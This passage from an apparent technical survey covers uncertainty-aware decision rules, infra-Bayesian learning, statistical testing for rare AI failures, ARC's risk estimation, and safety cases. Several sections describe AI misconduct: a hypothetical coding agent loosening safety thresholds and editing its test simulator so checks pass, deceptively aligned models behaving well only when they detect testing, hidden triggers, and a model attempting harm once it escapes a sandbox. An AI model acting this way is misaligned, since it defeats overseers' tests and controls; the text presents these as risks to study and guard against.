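C is a credal set that contains every mixture of its members. Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, start from axioms about preferences and prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if they followed the rule. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their preferences also determine C uniquely.

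The axioms differ from the Bayesian ones mainly in what they require of mixtures. A Bayesian who prefers f to g should also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, whatever h is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if h pays the same amount whatever happens. In Ellsberg's urn, let f, g and h be bets on red, black and yellow. The coin toss between red and yellow has a lowest expected payoff of 1, while the one between black and yellow has an expected payoff of exactly 2 whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. Under another axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

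If C contains a single distribution, the rule is Bayesian. If C contains every distribution over the environments, the rule is maximin, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst environment. The two standards are therefore extreme cases of one rule. The designers of the two-button panel who gave inconsistent answers could use a credal set in which button A is good with a probability between 0.98 and 0.995. Pressing A then scores −1.02 at worst, so the agent waits. If the range were 0.992 to 0.999, the worst score would be about +0.19 and the agent would press A, which a maximin agent without a sensor would never do.

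### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, uses sets of probabilities because real agents cannot count on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among their hypotheses. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy points out that even AIXI's assumption that the world is computable excludes a world that contains another AIXI, which is uncomputable.

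A learner can have an excellent guarantee when one of its hypotheses is true and still behave absurdly when none is. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one of which always incurs a higher loss. The agent takes the worse action as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better one. Suppose that under all its hypotheses the observations are independent draws whose probabilities depend only on the action taken. If both actions give the same probabilities, the chance that the alternation lasts 20 rounds is at most about one in a million, so the policy has very little regret. But if the observations always alternate, the agent takes the worse action forever.

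In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis is a law, meaning a convex set Λ of environments that all share some regularity. The agent plans as if an opponent, nicknamed Murphy, knew its policy and could pick any environment in the set:

V(π, Λ) = the minimum of V(π, e) over all e in Λ.

The regret of π under Λ is the highest V(π′, Λ) that any policy π′ achieves, minus V(π, Λ). Learnability has the same definition as for environments, except that regret must go to zero under every law in the class as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The true environment now only has to belong to one of the laws, rather than be a hypothesis itself.

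For example, suppose an agent can pull lever A or lever B. Under the first law, A pays 1 with a probability of at least 0.6 at every pull, and B's payments can follow any pattern. Under the second law, the levers are swapped. The best guarantee under either law is 0.6 per round. The agent can learn both laws by pulling whichever lever has the higher average so far and trying the other ever more rarely. Under the first law, A's average settles at 0.6 or above. If Murphy makes B pay well for a thousand rounds and then stop, B's average sinks below A's and the agent switches back, so its earnings from B also average about 0.6 or more. This works even if no computer could produce the pattern of B's payments.

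A law that covers too little can still permit foolish habits. Suppose an agent loses 10 in each round where it sees a 1, nothing where it sees a 0, and 1 more whenever it acts foolishly. It sees a 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square), which is about 61% of rounds. If it has a habit of acting foolishly when it sees this sequence, it loses about 7.1 per round. If its only law allows any sequence, the worst case is a 1 in every round, for a loss of 10 per round, so the habit does not weaken the guarantee. But if we add the law that rounds divisible by 4 or 9 always show a 0, a sensible agent loses at most 6.7 per round. The agent with the habit then has a regret of about 0.4 and has not learned the law. A partial description of the sequence can therefore be enough to rule out the habit, but it has to account for most of what the agent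 sees.

### How fast can such an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that makes T decisions in a row. It chooses an action a, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model M gives each action a convex set M(a) of distributions over observations. Nature can choose any distribution in M(a) and can base its choice on everything that has happened so far. If f(a) is the lowest expected reward that M(a) allows, the regret is

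T · (the largest f(a) over all actions) − the agent's expected total reward,

in the worst environment consistent with M.

The algorithm uses a simulated prediction market to forecast what each action will lead to. Each model has a bettor who profits if that model is true and the market's forecasts keep falling outside what the model allows. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits if the forecasts keep predicting more reward than arrives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep profiting and the forecasts cannot stay wrong or too optimistic for long. With 1,000 models and a failure probability of 1%, the sum of the expected squared errors is at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

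The algorithm then chooses actions that either earn high reward or help tell the models apart. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up against models it cannot yet distinguish from its forecast. If this coefficient falls fast enough as the forecasts improve, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If it falls too slowly, no algorithm can achieve a regret bound of the form T^q with q below 1.

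They apply this to robust Markov decision processes that the agent has to learn by acting in them. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their regret bound grows as H·√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and rewards scaled so that an episode is worth at most about 1, the average shortfall per episode is at most 0.1 after 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. On the same scale, the older bound is tighter until that point and looser afterwards. The new algorithm is too computationally inefficient to run on large problems, and it is not yet known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match its dependence on T.

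### Experiments with two levers

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. It handles only problems without changing states, such as a choice between two levers. Given a single prior as a check, the agent exactly matched a Bayesian agent's results in four ordinary two-lever problems.

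In the next experiment, an unknown mechanism resets the levers' chances of paying before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull. Its regret is at most 0.3 per pull, while the regret of a Bayesian whose prior favours the first lever can reach 0.5. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever. The experiment therefore confirms that a bad prior can do harm, but it doesn't show that every prior does.

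The third test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has read the agent's policy. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box yields 10α dollars on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested. It was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The test does show that the method can handle a world where outcomes depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions.

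The last experiment adds a possible catastrophe. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying lever also has a small chance of yielding −1,000. The reported figures correspond to a 1% chance and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which lever pays better, but none over whether the world is risky.

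| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Only the lever that gives rewards more often can be dangerous, so the infra-Bayesian agent looks for the other one and stays with it. This protects it in risky worlds but lowers its reward by 0.4 per pull in safe ones. If designers correctly believe that 1% of worlds are risky, this caution lowers the average reward by about 30 per run, even after counting the catastrophes it avoids.

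The contrast with the misinformed Bayesian also depends on how extreme that agent's prior is. If a Bayesian agent gives risky worlds a probability of q, it values the better-paying lever at 0.7 − 10q per pull and the other lever at 0.3, so it prefers the worse-paying lever once q exceeds 4%. Designers who were merely unsure and gave risky worlds a probability of 10% would have built a Bayesian agent as careful as the infra-Bayesian one.

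### When new information overturns the plan

An agent with a credal set has to update it as evidence arrives, and the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, can make the agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a bet on Ellsberg's urn pays 6 if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, the bettor is told so and then chooses red or black, winning 6 if the choice is correct. Beforehand, planning to choose black is better, because that plan is worth 4 under every distribution in the set, while planning to choose red could be worth as little as 2. Once the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow and updates, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1. Choosing red is now worth at least 2, while choosing black could be worth 0, so the bettor switches to red, even though the original plan already allowed for this news.

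The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that the credal set should be rectangular, the condition that Iyengar's robust agents also rely on. Any probability for the announcement can then be combined with any probability for what follows it, so the overall probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1. The plan to choose black is now worth 0 at worst and the plan to choose red is still worth 2, so the bettor plans on red from the start and sticks to it. This makes the bettor consistent, but it discards the one firm fact about the urn, that a third of the balls are red.

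Infra-Bayesian agents instead keep a record of what they would have earned if things had gone differently. Let b be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent does not rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It adds 6 · (2/3 − b), the expected payoff from yellow, to the value of each choice:

red: 6 · 1/3 + 6 · (2/3 − b) = 6 − 6b, which is at least 2

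black: 6b + 6 · (2/3 − b) = 4.

The agent sticks with black. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that this rule is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had described. The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on something that did not happen. If yellow had paid nothing, the same agent would have chosen red after the same announcement. This looks odd in a person, but it matters less to designers, who choose a whole policy in advance and want the agent to carry it out.

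The rule also deals with a related puzzle, in which learning makes a credal set wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion, and reports whether the two "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. Before the report, the probability of heads is 1/2. After a report of a match, it equals the unknown share of red balls, and after a report of no match, it equals the share of black balls, so in both cases it could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst-case value of a bet that pays 6 on heads therefore falls from 3 to 0. An agent that updates in the obvious way would then swap the bet for a certain 2, so it would pay to avoid hearing the report. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, an agent that planned to bet regardless of the report still values betting at 3 after a match, and values the swap at only 1 in the worst case.

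### Levers that keep paying, and hot stoves

In the experiment with the resetting levers, the infra-Bayesian agent never switches to the first lever, even if that lever pays on every trial. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary could make the first lever look attractive and stop paying once the agent relies on it. But the agent refuses because it was given a single law, under which the past carries no information about the next pull. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under many laws does exploit a friendly environment. Its average reward approaches or exceeds the best guarantee that any true law in its class provides. If its designers add the law that the first lever always pays with a probability of at least 0.65, and that law is true, the agent has to discover this and earn about 0.65 per trial on average. To do so, it must keep trying the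 first lever, which makes it less cautious.

A stranger problem arises when events go better for the agent than any of its laws can explain. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, which together outweigh a burn. It has now done better overall than its laws guarantee, so it could touch the stove again without breaking any regret bound. The agent that acted foolishly on the square-free sequence had the same freedom, because it was losing 7 per round when its only law allowed a loss of 10.

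A commenter replied that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. The commenter agreed that the regret bound does not forbid the behaviour, proposed a stricter requirement, and then withdrew it because two laws can both be true but have no best policy in common. A guarantee of this kind sets only a minimum standard. Designers who want sensible behaviour beyond that minimum need laws that account for good fortune as well as bad, and the post found no simple way to write one that limits average losses over a lifetime.

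### Who chooses the set?

Ellsberg called the set of reasonable distributions subjective, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows only that consistent preferences reveal such a set. Designers who could not choose a single probability must now choose the endpoints of a range, and the agent's decision can be just as sensitive to those. In the panel example, the agent waits if the range starts at 0.990 but presses if it starts at 0.991.

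Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) argue in *Credal Learning Theory* that designers can infer a credal set from several training sets, using the differences between them to estimate how much the world varies. This suits variation that appears in the data, but someone still has to decide whether the credal set should account for a hazard that appears in none of the training sets.

Ellsberg's formula combines the two standards. It gives weight ρ to the expected payoff under a person's best estimate and 1 − ρ to the lowest expected payoff over the reasonable set. If the best estimate for black is 1/3 and ρ is 1/4, a bet on black scores 0.5. This is the same as applying Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to a narrower set, in which the probability of black runs from 1/12 to 7/12. Designers can therefore express confidence in their best estimate by shrinking the set around it, but they have to choose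 ρ themselves.

### Traps remain

Traps remain unlearnable when beliefs are sets of probabilities. An ordinary environment is a law with one member, so the two environments in which the first press leads to heaven or hell are still an unlearnable pair. The 2025 bounds avoid this problem because M(a) is the same in every round, so no action can permanently lower the agent's guarantee. The −1,000 in the 2026 experiment is a very large loss but not a trap, because the agent continues to pull levers afterwards.

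Designers could put both environments into a single law. An agent that can toss a coin unseen by Murphy then secures an expected utility of 1/2. No agent can guarantee more, so its regret under that law is zero. As with the fair coin inside the environment, the danger no longer counts as a trap, but the agent still goes to hell half the time.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests several lines of research on traps, including an agent that can run programs internally and learn from their outputs, on the assumption that running most programs does no irreversible harm. Such an agent could work out more of what its beliefs imply before it acts, which would help it compute a good gamble. It still could not work out which button leads to heaven if its beliefs favour neither.

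## What can testing promise about rare catastrophes?

Designers who are unsure whether an agent is safe usually test it. They run it many times, count the failures and infer how often it will fail in use. This gives them a frequentist guarantee, which limits how often testing leads to a wrong conclusion, whatever the true failure rate is. The guarantee requires a great many trials but no prior.

### The rule of three

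Suppose an agent fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The designers reject every value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely, so the largest value they keep satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, designers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim that it is below one in a million, they need about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

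The 95% describes the test, which an agent with a failure rate of 3/n or more passes at most 5% of the time. To judge how far to trust a pass, a company also needs a prior for how common bad designs are. Suppose it tests 1,000 designs, of which 990 have a failure rate of exactly 3/n and 10 never fail. About 50 of the bad designs pass, along with all 10 good ones, so five out of six designs that pass are bad. Repeated attempts weaken the claim further. A team that tests a bad design 20 times, changing it between tests without improving it, has a 64% chance of at least one pass.

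A low failure rate can still be too high for a system that many people use. For N uses to have a 95% chance of passing without a failure, the failure rate p must be below about 0.05/N. Showing that takes about 58 failure-free trials for every use in deployment. In practice, tests are far shorter than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day.

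### Cars and aircraft

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. At the time, the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. The company would presumably update the software many times during the test, and miles driven before an update may not be evidence about the safety of the new version.

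Software that controls aircraft has to meet a much stricter standard, often no more than one failure in a billion hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) whether anyone could show that a program meets it. By the rule of three, this would take three billion hours of running without failure. A Bayesian with a weak prior does little better. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible, a system that has run for t hours without failing will survive another s hours with probability t/(t + s). After a failure-free run of any length, the chance of another equally long is 1/2. To get the risk on a ten-hour flight down to 10 in a billion, this Bayesian needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

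A stronger prior shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior, as it did with the ε/w bound. Suppose designers think a system is equally likely to never fail or to fail once in a million uses. After 1,000 clean tests, their probability that it never fails rises from 0.5 to 0.50025. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing cannot establish reliability this high, and that the other evidence engineers rely on, such as a careful design process, is too weak to make up the difference.

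### Building the test into the algorithm

Some algorithms run a test of this kind before returning a policy. Thomas and colleagues, whose insulin experiment is one example, call theirs Seldonian algorithms. The version they published in *Science* in 2019 splits its data into two parts. It uses the first part to search for a policy that does well on the ordinary objective and looks likely to pass the safety test. It then runs the test on the second part by calculating an upper limit on the measure of undesirable behaviour that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the limit is acceptable, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test needs separate data because a policy chosen for looking safe on some data will usually look safer on that data than it is.

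Suppose the user allows harm in at most 1% of cases, δ is 0.05, and the candidate policy does no harm in 10,000 test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that Thomas and colleagues use for strict guarantees, gives an upper limit of 1.22% on the rate of harm, so the algorithm returns nothing. They also offer Student's t-test, which needs less data but is only approximate. The approximation is dangerous for rare harms because a sample with no harm has no variation, so the t-test gives an upper limit of exactly zero. A policy that causes a disaster once in 20,000 cases has a 61% chance of passing the t-test this way.

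Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes a finished system and adjusts how cautious it is. For example, an agent might hand a case to a human whenever its own estimate of the risk exceeds some threshold. The loss is 1 if the agent acts and does harm, and 0 otherwise, so lowering the threshold can never increase the loss. The designers collect n calibration cases and choose the least cautious threshold at which

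(total loss on the n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case, so the expected loss on that case is at most α. With 9,999 calibration cases and α = 0.001, the threshold may let through up to nine harmful actions. With α at one in a million, the designers need at least 999,999 cases without a single harmful action. This is a third of what the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. The set they actually drew may give a threshold whose true rate of harm exceeds α.

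Seldonian algorithms assume that all cases, in the data and in later use, are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the next case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Both assumptions fail if the world changes between calibration and use.

### When use does not resemble the test

Suppose an agent fails only when its input contains a certain odd phrase, which occurs in one test input in ten million. It has a 74% chance of passing three million trials without a failure, and if it does, its designers claim a failure rate below one in a million. Attackers then discover the phrase and put it into 1% of the agent's inputs. The failure rate rises to 1%, which is 10,000 times the limit the designers claimed.

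Evaluations can miss failures even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from those failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. This is a sensible way to learn from failures that are small enough to recover from.

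Trials with real consequences may cause the catastrophe that designers want to rule out, and that catastrophe may end the trials. If the true rate is one in a million trials, three million trials have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Designers therefore test in simulations, where failure is harmless, but a capable agent may be able to distinguish a simulation from real use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Such a model passes every test it recognises, so designers would learn nothing more about its behaviour in use from ten times as many clean trials.

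AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, raises a related problem about training methods that guarantee honesty in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. With ε = 0.001, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions may be dishonest in about ten of them. The guarantee allows these to be any ten, and a hostile agent would pick the ones that matter most. The institute asks whether designers could limit what a system can do in those cases.

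### Forecasting from near misses

If the trials resemble actual use, designers can learn more from each one by measuring how close it came to failure. A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that usually draws a refusal might draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of queries and use the results to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

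Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that in many cases the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If the highest p is written as a power of 10, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks its exponent by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for 10,000 queries and about 0.017 for 100,000.

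The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Sets of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

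In another experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the small set had made the bad answer the more likely one. Those are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

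The forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. They also depend on a belief about the shape of the tail. A model with a hidden trigger gives no near misses on queries without the trigger, so there is nothing to extrapolate from. Later work builds on the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of individual queries more efficiently and uses the estimates to predict the highest risk among unseen queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that their tails are easier to forecast.

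### Estimating risk from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without having seen one, by analysing a model's internal calculations. Wu and Hilton began with language models of one to four layers, far smaller than those in public use. They tested methods for estimating how often a model, given random inputs of a certain kind, would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

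The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then reweight the results to correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution, a rare output on it counts one-thousandth as much. These methods still have to find inputs that produce the rare output, and ARC is more interested in methods that don't. One of those records the model's internal state on each of the 65,536 inputs, splits each state into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This yields about 4.3 billion artificial states from which to estimate the probability, but the estimate is biased if the two parts are not independent.

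Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output and so estimated its probability as zero, while the recombination method overestimated it. Their own method approaches the rare output in stages, so that a probability of 10⁻⁸ might become eight stages with a probability of 1/10 each. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They suggest that an auditor checking a model for catastrophic risk may prefer the method that overestimates. The models still had at most four layers and the outputs were single tokens, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

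*ARC progress update*, a post about the centre's work in 2025, uses an example to show why it might be possible to do much better than random sampling. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. We would need to sample about 10¹⁸ runs to see it happen. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition from a few million runs and multiply the three estimates. The hard part is establishing the structure, including the independence.

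ARC also wants its estimators not to generalise from a model's behaviour on tested inputs without a structural explanation for that behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests that it outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone checks. Sampling alone would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's kind of estimator would correct its estimate for those 100 inputs and keep its estimate for the others at one half until it had a structural reason to change it. If that could work for a large model, a deceptive model would gain nothing by behaving well in tests.

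So far it works for much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the distribution of a network's inputs and calculate an approximate distribution of activity for each layer in turn, without running any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and training adds structure that the estimator has to take into account. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a member of the team, says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that type. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, or on how to define the outcomes it wants.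 It has since opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. This work does not yet give developers a bound on the chance that a model in use will cause a catastrophe.

### What developers offer instead

Developers have begun to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlined how to assemble them from measures that improve a model's behaviour and measures that limit the harm if it misbehaves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases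 for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for research, use by staff, and release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. According to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, models are trained without internet access, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely.

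Of these safeguards, the sandbox comes closest to a worst-case guarantee. As long as the sandbox holds, a model without a connection cannot do harm over the internet, whatever its goals. The 35-second halt limits how long bad behaviour lasts once someone has noticed it and given the order. The alignment tests provide evidence from samples, so they depend on the assumptions that sampling requires. Developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable based on their own beliefs. This standard is less demanding than designer-belief optimality, because a system can be acceptably safe even if a better design was available.

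The designers' beliefs matter most when the safety argument combines several safeguards. Suppose tests show that a model tries to do serious harm in fewer than one run in 1,000, and engineers think the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing in any given run. If the two are independent, both happen in fewer than one run in 100,000. But the model might try to do harm only when it has found a way out of the sandbox, in which case the limit is one in 1,000. The engineers cannot find out which figure is right by testing the model and the sandbox separately. Formally verifying the sandbox could replace some of their beliefs about it with proof.

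## What can be guaranteed when the goal itself is uncertain?

Designers have to define failure before they can count an agent's failures or prove a bound on them. Failure is easy to define for a mail sorter and much harder for an agent that runs a company's software. Its designers can write down only part of what they want, or they can train the agent on examples of it. Either way, the agent pursues a proxy, a stated or learned goal that stands in for the true one. Most of the guarantees so far took the utility function as given, so they offer no protection if the agent pursues the wrong one.

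### A scale for catastrophe

Regret does not distinguish missed opportunities from disasters, so Marklund and colleagues look for another scale. They also reject comparison with the worst possible result, which a capable and malicious agent would produce. The usual worry about AI is that an agent does harm as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. People who clear a rainforest harm its animals in this way, which is terrible for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture.

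Their own scale runs between the baseline value, V∅, which is the expected utility if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value, V⊥. Orthogonal value is the expected utility of a sequence of states that is unrelated to what the designers want. Formally, the sequence is independent of their true reward function and follows the simplest distribution, meaning the one with the shortest program. A performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

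V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅.

A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world slightly worse than the baseline, so η is close to 0. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary arrangement of its parts.

Marklund and colleagues give an example on a 48-by-48 grid. Reward is highest near one randomly placed square and lowest near another. Past human effort has brought the world fairly close to the good square, and without an agent people keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from further progress. A sequence unrelated to the reward is as likely to pass near the bad square as the good one, so the orthogonal value is 0. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

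The argument that orthogonal value is disastrous in a richer world relies on an example from the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. A very short program can describe a uniformly random arrangement of a billion blocks. That arrangement almost certainly contains no parks or houses, and no giant spider-shaped buildings, which this player would hate even more than an empty plain. A program short enough to count as simplest has no room to describe either kind of structure. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. The definition also fails if the baseline is no better than the orthogonal value, as might happen in a world where people were making things steadily worse.

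V is an average over the designers' prior, so it can be high even when some possible outcomes are disastrous. Suppose a design scores 8.8 on the grid in 90% of cases and 0 in the other 10%. Its average is 7.92, which is above the baseline, so the definition does not count it as catastrophic to any degree, even though it destroys everything people had achieved in 10% of cases. Designers who care about those cases need a second measure, such as the probability, under their prior, of a result below 3.9.

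### How much a safe proxy must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, examines how much information about the true goal a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The agent's proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Designers can forbid this trick once they have thought of it, but they can't list every trick in advance.

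The theorem is a lower bound on the information. Let v be the value below which the designers consider a result catastrophic. Let u be roughly the value of maximising a reward function chosen without any knowledge of what they want. (Marklund and colleagues later dropped this yardstick for orthogonal value, because it depends on what such an agent would happen to achieve.) Let p be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taking whichever outcome is easiest. Then a proxy that avoids catastrophe on average must contain at least

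D(v‖u) / p

bits of information about the true goal, where D(v‖u) is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u.

The numerator reflects the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. It is divided by p because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designers need a list of about 1/p alternatives. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the numerator is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which designers could easily supply. If p is one in a trillion, it needs 290 gigabytes. The paper's estimate for the coding agent is far higher, because each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might have to contain millions or billions of them.

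That estimate depends on the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, however similar. An extension groups outcomes into clusters that share a reward, but the clusters are still independent. Real preferences are related across clusters. Nearly every future that people would welcome contains living people, so stating this briefly rules out an enormous number of clusters at once. The theorem also covers only goals that score outcomes and are fixed before the agent learns about its environment, so it does not apply to an agent that keeps asking its designers what they want. The result is therefore a serious argument against writing down a goal once and maximising it without limit, but the figure in terabytes should not be taken as an estimate for real preferences.

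### A proxy that is right almost everywhere

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when training guarantees that an agent's values match human values in nearly every state of the world. They let optimising power grow without limit, and call a proxy catastrophic if every way of maximising it ends in the state that people value least. A malicious agent would produce the same outcome, which Marklund and colleagues consider too extreme a benchmark.

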